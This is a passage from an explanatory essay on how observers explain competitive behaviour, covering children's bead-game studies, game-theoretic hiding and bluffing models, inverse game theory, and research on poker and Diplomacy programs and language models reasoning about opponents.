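She can make the perverse label harder to defend by finding other uses of the same pattern. If the pattern also makes Red send other robots east when they ask for the dock, then to keep the label she would have to suppose that Red is lying to them as well. It is uncertain whether a language model's states have enough uses of this kind. Smith and colleagues think that a language model's beliefs and goals are hard to establish at best, and that at worst there may be no fact of the matter for current models.

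In the solo case, the mentalistic account adds little to predictions of Red's behaviour, because Red's beliefs match the facts. It helps more with telling apart goals that usually go together. MacDermott and colleagues' measure could not show that Red goes to the dock in order to charge, but an engineer who can edit Red's beliefs could test this by setting its battery reading to 100%. If Red then stays away from the dock, it wanted the charge, and if it still goes, it wants something else there. This test requires access to Red's software, and a rival company whose robot meets Red at the dock could normally observe only Red's behaviour.

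## Why competition is hard to explain by a shared objective

A mentalist can readily explain the dock case. Red and Blue both want to charge, and each gets in the other's way because only one dock is free. Someone who explains actions by facts instead of desires has to find facts that make sense of what both robots do. Perner and Roessler argue that pure teleology, which ignores each agent's own view of the facts and values, cannot do this. They predicted from this that three-year-olds, if they are pure teleologists, should fail to understand competition, just as they fail to predict where Maxi will look for his chocolate.

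### The argument

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Pure teleology explains an action by a goal only if the goal is desirable.
2. Whether an outcome is desirable is a fact about the outcome, and it does not vary from one person to another.
3. In a contest, the players' goals exclude each other.
4. Two outcomes that exclude each other cannot both be desirable.
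5. So pure teleology can explain the moves of one player at most.

*The practical other* applies this to a game in which children build stacks of beads and may take beads from one another. One child's goal is to finish her stack, and her rival's goal is to make it smaller. If it is desirable that she finishes the stack, her rival has no good reason to take beads from it.

The fourth premise is true only if "desirable" means best overall. Rain tomorrow would be good for the garden and a dry day would be good for the picnic, so both outcomes are good in some way, but they cannot each be better overall than the other. Perner and colleagues require only that a goal be good "in some minimal sense", which makes the first premise plausible but the fourth one false.

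A defender of the argument can reply that a weak reason doesn't explain an action if there was a stronger reason against it. Reasons are also public on this theory, so the good of Blue's charging is a reason for Red too. *Pro-social cognition* (Roessler and Perner, 2015) concludes from this that teleology is closely tied to cooperation. Someone who only wanted to manipulate others would do better with a theory of mind, which would not keep drawing their attention to reasons to help. Roessler and Perner add that people may notice such a reason and still not act on it, perhaps because they have more pressing ones. So a pure teleologist could see some point in both players' moves, but would still have to explain why each player always finds the reasons on their own side more pressing.

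### The bead game

Priewasser, Roessler and Perner (2013), in *Competition as rational action*, tested the prediction on 71 kindergarten children aged 3 to 5. The children played in groups of three. They took turns throwing a die and putting the number of beads it showed on their own stand, and the first to fill their stand won. The experimenters told them they could take the beads from a common basket or "poach" them from another player.

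Suppose each stand holds ten beads, you and a rival have five each, and you throw a two. You will have seven beads whether you take two from the basket or poach them from her, but poaching leaves her needing seven more instead of five. Poaching doesn't fill your stand any sooner, so its point is to hold her back.

The children also heard two false-belief stories like Maxi's. Those who passed this test poached two and a half times as often as those who failed. Older children might do better at everything, so the experimenters also measured verbal intelligence, inhibitory control and working memory. After controlling for these and for age, they found that understanding false beliefs still significantly predicted how often a child poached.

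Very few of the children who failed the test tended to poach, according to the University of Warwick's *Will to win forms at four years old*. They did not retaliate even when other players took their beads. Roessler considered this lack of retaliation especially significant, because a child who understood what the other player was trying to do should retaliate at least occasionally. Priewasser and colleagues concluded that children learn that people can differ over how to reach a goal at about the same time as they learn that people can differ over which goals are worth reaching. They can then use teleology-in-perspective for both kinds of difference.

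The correlation supports the theory, but the theory is about how children explain what others do, and poaching is something they do themselves. A child might understand the point of poaching but think it rude. The lack of retaliation makes this less likely, although a child who has learned not to take other people's things may hold back even when provoked. With three players, poaching also slows down only one of two rivals, so a child who uses the basket instead may not be giving up much of an advantage. *Preschoolers understand the normativity of cooperatively structured competition* (Schmidt, Hardecker and Tomasello, 2016) notes that only 26% of all moves in the game were poaching moves.

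### Do children understand desires before beliefs?

Many psychologists think that children understand desires before beliefs. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2007), in *"This way!", "No! That way!"*, found that three-year-olds were quite good at saying what two people wanted when their desires were incompatible, though most of the children failed the false-belief test. In a typical task about incompatible desires, two people share a boat that has reached a fork in a river, and one wants to go left and the other right.

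Priewasser and colleagues replied that a child can solve such tasks by thinking about one person at a time. The pairs of payoffs below illustrate this. The first number is what the child or first person gets, and the second is what the other one gets.

| Task | One option | The other option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boat at the fork | Go left: 1, 0 | Go right: 0, 1 |
| Bead game, for each bead | Use the basket: 1, 0 | Poach: 1, −1 |
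| Race across a river | Only the child advances: 1, 0 | Both advance: 1, 1 |

In the boat task, each person prefers the option that benefits her. In the other two tasks, the child gets 1 either way, so she has no reason to prefer one option over the other unless she takes her rival's aim into account.

The river race comes from *Do children understand desires before they understand beliefs?* (Proft, Hoss and colleagues, 2021). In it, 81 three-year-olds raced a hand puppet called Sticky across a painted river to win a sticker. Each player needed two blocks as stepping stones. The experimenter secretly controlled an arrow that pointed to one of two trays, and each player received whatever blocks that tray held for them. For 42 of the children, one tray held a block for the child and the other held a block for Sticky, as in the boat task. The other 39 had the payoffs in the last row of the table.

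The experimenters asked the children which tray they wanted the arrow to point to and which one Sticky wanted. In each of two trials, a child scored a point for getting both answers right, so guessing would give an average of 0.5. Both groups did better than that (p < 0.001 for the first and p = 0.04 for the second). So did the 60 children who had not reliably passed the false-belief test, with averages of 1.12 and 0.81. After controlling for age, Proft and colleagues found no significant correlation between understanding false beliefs and any of their measures of understanding desires. They concluded that children understand desires first.

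The second group's result is weaker than it looks. Sticky gets a block from one tray and nothing from the other, so a child can work out what Sticky wants without thinking about the race. Only her answer about herself depends on rivalry. A child who always got Sticky's answer right and guessed at random about herself would average 1.0, more than the 0.81 these children scored. The evidence that three-year-olds understand competition is therefore weak, though the evidence from the first group, whose task had the same payoffs as the boat, is good.

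When the children chose a tray themselves, those in the second group picked the one that favoured only them no more often than chance. Proft and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted to be nice to Sticky, since even two-year-olds tend to choose an option that gives something to both. The choice also mattered little in the first of the two rounds, because a child could let Sticky advance and still win in the second.

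Later studies make it less likely that a missing concept is the whole problem, though they have not settled the dispute. In Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues (2022), children again understood desires before beliefs, this time when someone wanted something undesirable. Fizke et al. (2014) found that self-control and related skills matter for understanding both desires and beliefs, especially when the child's own desire or belief conflicts with the other person's, as it always does in a contest.

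Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021) asked four-year-olds to give another person a false belief, either so that both would win stickers or so that only the child would. The children did better when cooperating. Both tasks require an understanding of false beliefs, so something else must make the competitive one harder. *Competition in Early Childhood* (Keleş, 2026), a review of 56 studies, reports that four-year-olds reasoned better about other people's differing desires after briefly cooperating, but not after briefly competing.

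These experiments cannot show that the four premises are true. Children might misunderstand contests for some other reason, and adults might understand them in a way that doesn't involve desires.

### Good for one player, bad for the other

The obvious objection to the second premise is that an outcome can be good for one player and bad for another. "Winning would be good for Anna" and "winning would be good for Ben" can both be true, even though only one of them can win. On this view, each player has a good reason to try, and Anna even has a good reason to poach, because taking Ben's beads makes her more likely to win. Young children seem able to understand this too. According to Proft and colleagues, Perner and Roessler's theory allows that young children understand that some things are good for particular people.

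It is harder to say what makes winning good for Anna. Food is good for a hungry person even if she doesn't feel like eating, but winning a bead game with no prize is good for Anna mainly because she wants to win. A child who doesn't care about winning loses nothing by coming last. In such games, the objection still relies on separate desires, though it describes them as what is good for each player. It works better for two hungry animals competing for one carcass, because each animal's need for food is a fact about its body.

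Red has no such needs, so its charging has to be good for whoever relies on its work. Suppose two rival companies share the building and each owns one robot. Red's charging is then good for one company and Blue's for the other, so a reason-based teleologist can explain both robots' driving without attributing a desire to either. There is still a conflict, but it is between people's interests.

### Goals that need no value

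Csibra and Gergely reject the first premise because their efficiency principle doesn't require a goal to be worth reaching. An observer can therefore attribute a separate goal to each player, as infants seem to do when they watch one ball chase another.

An observer can explain poaching with the goal state "my stand is full before yours", but that goal state already refers to the rival's progress. The simpler "my stand is full" isn't enough, because taking from the basket would fill the stand just as quickly.

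A second difficulty appears when both players move at once. In the dock case, whichever of the four combinations of lanes the robots choose, exactly one robot would have done better by choosing the other lane. The efficiency condition therefore explains only the winner's move, given what the other robot actually did. The shelf case is different because when the robots go to opposite ends, neither could have done better.

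One way to explain the loser's move is to look at its policy over many encounters. If Red takes each lane half the time, its average payoff is 0 whatever Blue does. If it takes the east lane 70% of the time, Blue can always cover east and bring Red's average down to 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4. So choosing at random is a good way to get the dock against a rival that learns, even though it often fails. This explains Red's policy without attributing any mental states to it, but it doesn't explain why Red went east today. If Red isn't choosing at random, the natural explanation is that it believed Blue would cover the west lane.

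Csibra and Gergely's version therefore explains competition much better than pure teleology does. It requires each player to have a separate goal, but not a separate desire.

### A game worth playing

Two people playing chess usually both want a proper game, and neither would enjoy it if the other let her win. One could therefore explain both players' moves by a shared goal, a well-played game. This challenges the third premise, because the two players' goals would no longer exclude each other. The philosopher Bernard Suits called someone who follows all the rules but doesn't try to win a "trifler", and a trifler spoils the game for the other player even when the other player wins.

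Schmidt and colleagues tested whether children expect an opponent to try to win. They had 24 three-year-olds and 24 five-year-olds play against a puppet called Max for stickers. Whoever built the higher tower of disks would win. Each player threw a die that showed one or two, and could take that many disks from the rival's tower or from a common tower. Sometimes Max played to win by putting the disks on his own tower, and sometimes he put them on the child's. He also sometimes broke the rules by taking two disks after throwing a one. The experimenters recorded whether the children protested.

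Children of both ages protested when Max kept the rules but helped them to win, even though his help brought them closer to the stickers. When he helped them and also broke the rules, only the five-year-olds still objected to the help. The three-year-olds protested only about the rule-breaking, and only when he was also helping them. Many children, especially the younger ones, didn't protest at all.

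Some three-year-olds wanted their opponent to oppose them, which seems to count against the claim that children of that age cannot understand competition. But the experimenter had told the children beforehand that, on his turn, Max tries to make his tower higher than theirs. Three-year-olds are keen to enforce rules, and they may have treated this as another rule. If so, they understood what Max was supposed to do without understanding why he would want to do it.

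Even among adults, a shared aim such as playing a proper game of chess doesn't replace the players' separate aims. In a proper game each player tries to win, so we can't describe the shared aim without mentioning two conflicting ones. The shared aim explains why Black resists at all, but to explain why Black took the bishop, we have to say how the capture helps Black.

Many contests also lack a shared aim. Schmidt and colleagues point out that companies compete for customers within the law, as chess players compete within the rules of chess. But the pricing programs that kept prices high did not aim for a properly competitive market, although lawmakers and customers wanted one. Red and Blue never agreed to race for the dock, either. If Blue broke down on the way, Red would have no reason to be disappointed.

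### Robots and programs with opposed rewards

For the dock case, there is a proof that no shared objective will do, whether or not it is desirable. Suppose that a single utility function *w* explains both robots' choices, and write *w*(east, west) for its value when Red takes the east lane and Blue covers the west one. Red prefers the lane that Blue isn't covering, so

*w*(west, east) > *w*(east, east) and *w*(east, west) > *w*(west, west).

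Blue prefers to cover the lane that Red is taking, so

*w*(east, east) > *w*(east, west) and *w*(west, west) > *w*(west, east).

Putting these together gives

*w*(west, east) > *w*(east, east) > *w*(east, west) > *w*(west, west) > *w*(west, east).

The first and last terms are the same, and no number is greater than itself, so no such function exists. The total of the robots' payoffs doesn't explain their choices either. It is 0 in all four cases, so a team that cared only about the total would have no reason to choose one lane over another.

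Not every conflict leads to this contradiction. Suppose the robots choose only how fast to drive, and each does better by speeding, whatever the other does. The number of speeding robots is then a function that rises whenever either robot switches to the speed that is best for it. The economists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley called games with such a function potential games in 1996. Maximizing this function fits both robots' choices, but nobody in the warehouse wants as much speeding as possible. Perner and Roessler's demand for a worthwhile goal explains why it would be odd to call this the robots' goal.

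Developers create this kind of conflict on purpose when they train programs against each other. In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, in which teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek. The hiders get a reward of 1 when they are all out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. The hiders learned to wall themselves in with boxes. The seekers then learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could move.

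Within a team, one objective explains who does what, as it does when Red and Blue clear shelves. But in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, locking a ramp helps the hiders only because the seekers would otherwise use it to find them, so an observer needs the seekers' goal to explain what the hiders do. Csibra and Gergely's version of teleology can supply both goals. A reason-based teleologist has more trouble, because it is hard to see what is good about either team's winning. She could say that both teams' efforts served the developers' aim of seeing what the agents would learn. This appeals again to the aim of a properly played game, and it explains why OpenAI ran the contest but not why the hiders locked a ramp.

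A chess program that learns by playing against itself uses the same network to choose White's moves and Black's, and a reward for one side is a penalty for the other. The goal that predicts its choice therefore switches each turn between a win for White and a win for Black. A mentalist could say that the program's desire changes with every move, or that it always wants the side it is playing to win. Either way, an observer has to know which side the program is playing to say what a move is for.

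### When people think the opponent is a machine

Psychologists have scanned people's brains during contests to find out whether competitors think about an opponent's mental states when they believe it is a machine.

In *Imaging the intentional stance in a competitive game* (Helen Gallagher and colleagues, 2002), volunteers played stone, paper, scissors in a scanner that measures blood flow in the brain. They believed they were playing a person in some rounds and a computer that followed set rules in others. The anterior paracingulate cortex, an area at the front of the brain, was more active when they thought the opponent was a person. The opponent's moves actually came from the same kind of random sequence in both cases, so the difference probably came from what the players believed.

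Sören Krach and colleagues (2008), in *Can Machines Think?*, compared four opponents: a computer, a simple robot with arms that pressed buttons, a humanoid robot and a person. All four actually played at random. The more human the opponent seemed, the more activity there was in the medial prefrontal cortex and the right temporo-parietal junction, two areas that often respond when people think about others' thoughts. This suggests that people attribute mental states by degrees. But the participants were playing a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, so they may have been wondering whether to trust the opponent as well as how to beat it.

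*How do we think machines think?* (Thierry Chaminade and colleagues, 2012) also used stone, paper, scissors. Participants believed they were playing against a person, a humanoid robot with artificial intelligence or a computer that chose at random. The same two brain areas responded only to the person. Some areas involved in attention and planning responded most to the person, less to the robot and least to the random computer. So people may have tried harder against the robot than against the computer without thinking about the robot's mind.

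These results conflict over humanoid robots, possibly because the games differed. They are also hard to interpret because the same brain areas are active in other tasks. The right temporo-parietal junction, for example, also responds when something unexpected catches a person's attention. In 2012, McKell Carter and colleagues obtained more specific evidence from a simplified game of poker. Activity in the temporo-parietal junction helped predict whether a player would bluff a human opponent, but not whether they would bluff a computer.

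None of the three earlier studies can show whether it helps to think of a machine as having desires. The opponents moved at random, so no attribution could have helped the players predict the next move. The machines were also much less capable than current ones, and people's expectations of an artificial opponent have probably changed.

Darija Barak and Miguel Costa-Gomes (2025) used choices instead of brain scans to study how people play against language models. In their game, each player picks a number, and the one closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. If you expect the others to pick low, you should pick lower still, and if everybody follows this reasoning to the end, everybody picks zero. People chose lower numbers against language models than against other people, mainly because more of them chose zero. The players who chose zero explained that the models reason well and,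 more surprisingly, that they tend to cooperate. Players who give the first explanation assume the model is rational, and they can do so without deciding whether it wants to win.

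## Inferring the goals of rival agents from how they play

The players in those experiments all knew what they were playing for. A company whose robot meets Red at the dock may have to infer Red's goal from its movements alone. Most methods of inferring a goal from choices treat everything around the agent as fixed, like the walls of a maze. But a rival reacts to the agent, and an observer who ignores this can attribute the wrong goal no matter how long she watches.

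### A token at X or Y

Suppose program A hides a token at one of two sites, X or Y. Program B, which can't see where the token is, then searches one site. A's only goal is to keep B from finding the token. For B, finding the token is worth 2 at X and 1 at Y. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| Hiding game | B searches X | B searches Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A hides at X | 0, 2 | 1, 0 |
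| A hides at Y | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Neither program can settle on one site. If A always used X, B would always search X, and A would do better to switch to Y. A pair of policies is an equilibrium if neither program gains by changing only its own. This game has one equilibrium, in which both programs choose at random. A program has a reason to abandon a random policy unless both sites are equally good for it, and that depends on what the other program does.

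- Let *p* be the probability that A hides the token at X. B can expect 2*p* from searching X and 1 − *p* from searching Y. These are equal when 2*p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* = 1/3.
- Let *q* be the probability that B searches X. The token stays hidden with probability 1 − *q* at X and *q* at Y. These are equal when *q* = 1/2.

A therefore hides the token at X one time in three, and B searches each site half the time. A's frequencies reveal B's values. A uses Y twice as often as X because B values finding the token at X twice as much as finding it at Y. If B valued X three times as much as Y, A would hide the token at X one time in four, but B would still search each site half the time.

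An observer who ignores B sees A choose Y two times in three and concludes that A prefers Y. If she assumes that A picks each site with a probability proportional to e^utility, she can calculate that A's utility for Y is ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than for X. More data will only make her more confident. She also wrongly concludes that B doesn't care which site it searches.

Adding B's searches to the description of A's surroundings doesn't help. B searches each site half the time, so the token has an even chance of staying hidden wherever A puts it. MacDermott and colleagues' measure would therefore score A at 0 for keeping the token hidden and at about 0.06 nats for having it at Y.

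The correct reading depends on assuming that both programs are in equilibrium. If A were more cautious, it could use each site half the time. B would then find the token half the time whatever it did, so A would do exactly as well as in equilibrium, but an observer could learn nothing about B's values from A's choices.

### Two mice and one cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard use an example of two mice to argue that measures of goal-directedness built for a single agent fail when agents influence each other. The mice are in a grid with cheese at one end. Neither knows its own position, but each can smell the cheese and takes the other's decision into account. They either cooperate, so that both benefit if one finds the cheese, or compete to reach it first.

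Suppose the second mouse sees the first mouse move away from the cheese. If they are cooperating, the first mouse has no reason to mislead its partner, so it probably has a poor sense of smell. If they are competing, it may be bluffing to draw its rival away. An outside observer who scores each move separately would count the bluff as evidence that the first mouse doesn't want the cheese, even though it is bluffing to get the cheese.

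The second mouse could try to estimate how likely a bluff is. Suppose that one mouse in five has a poor nose and goes the wrong way half the time, while the others always smell the cheese correctly but bluff a quarter of the time. Of 100 mice, 10 will then move away from the cheese by mistake and 20 as a bluff, so a bluff is twice as likely as a mistake. But how often mice bluff depends on how often bluffs work. If the second mouse ignored every move away from the cheese, its rival would have no reason to keep bluffing, and the estimate would no longer be accurate. As Rajcic and Søgaard point out, even a mouse that sees the other move first has to know the rule behind the move before it can decide what to do.

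### Beliefs about beliefs

Rajcic and Søgaard consider two formal ways to model such a contest. One is the multi-agent influence diagram, which Daphne Koller and Brian Milch described in 2003. It is a graph that shows chance events, each player's decisions and payoffs, and what the player knows when making each decision. For the mice, the diagram would include their positions, what each can smell, where each goes and what each gains.

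The diagram attributes a utility function and some information to each player. All the players share the same correct picture of the game, so their beliefs differ only because they have observed different things. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium. If only one mouse's best policy depends on the other's, the modeller can solve for the other mouse's policy first. When the mice compete, each one's best policy depends on the other's, so the modeller has to solve for both at once. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of decisions. A mouse that makes ten two-way choices has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible routes, and two such mice have more than a million pairs of routes.

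Interactive POMDPs, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005, model a game from one player's point of view. An ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes an agent that can't see the whole state of the world and acts on the probability it assigns to each possible state. In the interactive version, the agent is also uncertain about its rival. The second mouse would assign probabilities to several candidate models of the first, such as a mouse that wants the cheese but can't smell it, a mouse that is bluffing, and one that follows a simple rule and has no beliefs. The framework can attribute different beliefs to each player, including false beliefs about the other.

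Beliefs become nested when a candidate model represents a rival that also reasons about other players. The bluffing mouse has beliefs about its rival, including what the rival believes about it, and so on. With ten candidates to consider at each level, three levels already lead to 10³ = 1,000 models, so modellers have to limit the number of levels. This limit may not matter much for predicting people, who seldom reason beyond two or three levels, according to research that Rajcic and Søgaard cite.

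*A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) builds the levels from the bottom up. A level-0 player chooses at random or by some obvious rule. In the simpler of the paper's two versions, a player at each higher level makes the best response to the level just below. In the hiding game, this gives the following sequence.

| Level | Expects | Chooses |
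| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: A | Nothing in particular | X or Y at random |
| 1: B | A hides at random | Searches X, the more valuable site |
| 2: A | B searches X | Hides at Y |
| 3: B | A hides at Y | Searches Y |
| 4: A | B searches Y | Hides at X |
| 5: B | A hides at X | Searches X |

The sequence repeats from level 5, so a token at Y fits a hider that reasons at level 2, 6 or 10. An observer can't tell how deeply A reasons from where it hides the token.

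In the other version, a player allows for a mixture of lower levels and estimates the average level of its rivals from experience. If it starts with an estimate of 3/2 and then meets level-2 play in four rounds, the estimate rises to (3 + 8)/(2 + 4), or about 1.8. But the update assumes that the player can tell which level it has just met, which isn't always possible in the hiding game. No algorithm can find the best reply to a mixture of levels in every case, so Zhu and colleagues use an approximation in which the player plans as though all its uncertainty about the rival will end after the next move. They have not yet published experiments with the framework.

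Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these drawbacks that researchers should study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations, without first attributing mental states. In a simulation, an experimenter can change one player's policy and see how the other responds, which is a clear advantage.

### What play can reveal about payoffs

Inverse game theory uses observed play to infer which payoffs could have produced it. Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning does the same for games that unfold over many steps.

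*Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) tests how much it matters to treat the opponent as a player. Two simulated footballers moved around a 20-square grid, and when they collided, the ball changed hands with probability 0.6. The single-agent method treated the opponent as part of the environment, while the multi-agent method assumed that the two players' strategies were in equilibrium. The single-agent method estimated the rewards much less accurately. When the players could also shoot from a distance, it failed to recover how likely a shot from each square was to score.

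However, Lin and colleagues gave the multi-agent method both players' complete policies and the rules by which the game moved from one position to the next. They also assumed that the players' rewards were exactly opposed and that each player minimised its own maximum loss. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-sum Stochastic Games* (2018) relaxed the assumption of exactly opposed rewards and required only that the players be "foes", but it still started from known policies.

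Even if we know the players' policies completely, many payoffs remain possible. In an equilibrium, every action a player uses must be equally good for it, and no unused action can be better. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) studies the set of all payoffs that meet these conditions. The set always includes a payoff of zero for every outcome, since a player that gets the same payoff whatever it does has no reason to change its policy.

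The conditions don't even determine whether A wants to hide the token. Suppose A wanted B to find it. Since B searches each site half the time, both sites would still be equally good for A, and B's calculation would not change. The same frequencies would therefore still be an equilibrium. An observer could tell the two goals apart if B began to search X more often, because A would move the token to Y if it wanted to keep it from B and to X if it wanted B to find it.

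Rare actions cause another difficulty. Suppose there is a third site, Z, and A never uses it in 1,000 rounds. If A would never use Z, then Z may be far worse than the other sites, but if A uses Z once in a million rounds, equilibrium requires Z to be exactly as good as the others. The two policies look the same in the data but imply very different payoffs. Barbara and colleagues prove that this makes the full set of payoffs impossible to learn in general when play is exactly in equilibrium. The set becomes learnable if every action a player uses has at least some known minimum probability. Halving the error then takes about four times as many observations.

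Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that observing a single equilibrium can reveal little about the players' payoffs. Suppose two hunters can each hunt a stag or a hare, and an observer sees both choose the stag. She learns only that neither would do better by being the only one to switch to the hare. Their payoffs if both hunted hares could be anything, so she can't predict what one hunter would do if the other switched. She needs these missing payoffs to predict how a rival would act in a new situation.

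Mistakes can help. Freihaut and Ramponi suggest assuming that players choose better actions more often but not always, which also picks out a unique equilibrium. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, make this assumption for zero-sum games and work out when it determines the payoffs. Suppose that in the hiding game A now loses whatever B gains, and that the observer doesn't know the values *x* and *y* of a find at each site. She sees A hide at X 36% of the time and B search there 52% of the time. If both programs choose in proportion to e^utility, then

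ln(0.52/0.48) = 0.36*x* − 0.64*y* for B, and

ln(0.36/0.64) = −0.52*x* + 0.48*y* for A.

Solving the two equations gives values of about 2 and 1. The observer gets actual amounts, not just a ratio, because a payoff's size affects how often a player makes mistakes. Liao and colleagues prove that the payoffs are unique exactly when there are as many independent equations as unknowns. If the two sites were equally valuable, both programs would use each half the time, and both equations would reduce to *x* = *y*. She would then know that the values were equal but not how large they were. The method also requires her to know how error-prone the players are.

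Economists have a related problem with companies. A company's decision to enter a market shows what entry is worth to it only on average, over everything its rivals might do. In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (2026), Liu and Lin calculate how many different rival policies a researcher would have to observe to separate these cases. If the market can be in *M* states, rivals have *K* possible combinations of actions, and nothing restricts how the payoff depends on them, she needs at least

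(*M* × *K* − 1) / (*M* − 1), rounded up.

With ten states and four combinations, that is 39/9, which rounds up to five policies. She also has to see at least two different ways in which actions change the state of the market. Otherwise a change in expected future profit could offset a change in current profit and leave every choice the same. The company's payoffs have to stay the same throughout.

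Meeting these conditions may still not be enough in practice. Rivals that enter with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 follow three different policies, but the policies are so similar that they provide hardly any information. Liu and Lin, who caution that "Identified is not the same as measured," illustrate the problem with American Airlines and Southwest. In 2,204 quarterly observations of routes where both airlines appear, Southwest was active 95.4% of the time, so there is little evidence of how American behaves without it. Even the rival effect that was easiest to estimate had an interval about six times as wide as the whole range of observed behaviour. Narrowing it to that range would take about 35 times as much information.

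Researchers can reduce the computation needed to infer payoffs by restricting the form the payoffs can take. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) reports that, with a suitable choice of parameters, a computer can find payoffs that fit an equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning that the time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Other payoffs may still fit the same equilibrium.

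### Libratus and Cicero

In 2017 Libratus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four leading professionals without inferring what they wanted. They played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Libratus had computed an approximate equilibrium in advance by playing against itself, and it worked out a more detailed strategy as each hand developed. It kept track of which cards an opponent might hold, but it didn't model any opponent's character or habits. Overnight it filled in the parts of its own strategy that the professionals had been probing.

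Libratus could do without such a picture because of the game it played. Two-player poker is a zero-sum game, so the rules already give the opponent's payoffs. In such a game, an equilibrium policy also can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. (With the small advantage of position in poker, this holds when the players take turns to start.)

In 2022, Meta announced Cicero, an AI agent that played Diplomacy. In this board game, seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. No policy is safe against six opponents who may join forces, so a player needs to know who is likely to help and who is likely to attack. Cicero predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversations, chose its own moves in response, and used these planned moves to guide what its language model wrote. In 40 online games, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents.

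Unlike Libratus, Cicero inferred players' plans, but it took their basic aim of controlling territory from the rules. In the hiding game, A needs to know B's values to calculate its equilibrium policy, and the rules of most contests outside board games don't specify those values.

### Language models at hide-and-seek and poker

Language models start a game without a computed strategy, so researchers have asked whether they work out what a rival believes. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker scores 1 for choosing the same place as the hider and −1 otherwise, and the hider scores the opposite. In the main tests, a model played 20 matches of 50 rounds against each opponent. The opponents were programs, some of which updated explicit beliefs about the model's next move. The researchers therefore knew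 exactly what these opponents believed and how likely they were to choose each place, which nobody could know about a human player.

Models often played better without understanding their opponent better. Training on good moves raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from −13.5 to 2.3 per match as a seeker against the most advanced opponent in its training. A second version, which also learned to describe the opponent's strategy, improved its score too. But when Xie and colleagues asked this version what the opponent believed, its estimates were less accurate than if it had always answered 50%. A model can win with poor estimates because it only needs to identify the likelier side. If the opponent will hide on the left with probability 0.9, a seeker that estimates the probability at 0.51 still makes the best choice.

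OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also had difficulty working out its opponent's belief from the opponent's play. On 54 decisions from recorded matches, it chose the best move 66.7% of the time when it relied on its own estimate of that belief, and 96.3% when the researchers supplied the true one. In a separate test, its own estimates were again worse than a constant estimate of 50%. The model could evidently use a correct belief, but doing so may not take much understanding, since a hider that learns where the seeker expects to find it only has to go to the other place.

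Asking a model to reason about its rival helped in some cases. When GPT-5.4 had to state the opponent's strategy and likely move, and the best reply to it, before choosing, it gained 9 points per match as a hider, equivalent to winning four or five more rounds out of 50, but showed no clear gain as a seeker. Elif Akata and colleagues found in 2025 that prompting a model to predict its partner's move can also improve coordination.

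*Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026) reported much more impressive results from poker. In each of 20 sessions, three agents running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 played up to 100 hands of Texas hold'em. Lin and Hou varied whether the agents could keep notes between hands and whether they received strategy advice, with five sessions for each combination. They distinguished simple bluffs, in which an agent raised with a weak hand, from bluffs made because the agent predicted that a particular opponent would fold.

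| Condition | Hands with a simple bluff | Hands with an opponent-based bluff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes and advice | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Notes only | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| Advice only | 14.0% | 0% |
| Neither | 19.8% | 0% |

In one case, an agent noted that an opponent called Doyle "folds to aggression on the turn", the second-to-last round of betting. It then raised with a nine and a six three rounds in a row, and Doyle folded.

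Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for agents to model their opponents in this way, but their experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. Another copy of Claude judged how well the agents modelled their opponents by reading their notes, and Lin and Hou had told the agents without memory not to write any. Those agents could have formed views about their opponents within a hand without writing them down. Lin and Hou also told the agents that received no strategy advice to track their opponents, so these agents did not do it entirely unprompted.

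The notes were not very accurate. Of 56 descriptions of opponents, 55.4% pointed in the right direction, which is not significantly better than chance. The more emphatic descriptions did tend to be about opponents whose play was unusual. After an agent first described an opponent, its play against that opponent changed about twice as much as the play of agents without notes changed at arbitrary points, but the effect was not significant in one of the statistical tests. The agents were copies of one model, so there may have been few lasting differences between them.

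### What each account predicts about a bluff

In the simplest poker bluff, an agent holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The pot contains one chip, and the agent can bet one more. Its rival can then fold, or call by matching the bet. Calling wins two chips against a bluff and loses one against an unbeatable hand. If a share *b* of the agent's bets are bluffs, calling and folding are equally good when 2*b* = 1 − *b*, the same equation as in the hiding game. In equilibrium, then, one bet in three is a bluff. A bluff wins one chip if the rival folds and loses one if the rival calls, so the rival calls half the time.

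| Account | The agent bluffs when |
| --- | --- |
| Teleological explanation | a bet will in fact make the rival fold |
| Intentional stance | bluffing is rational, given what the agent ought to believe about the rival |
| Mentalistic account | it wants the pot and believes that a bet will make the rival fold |

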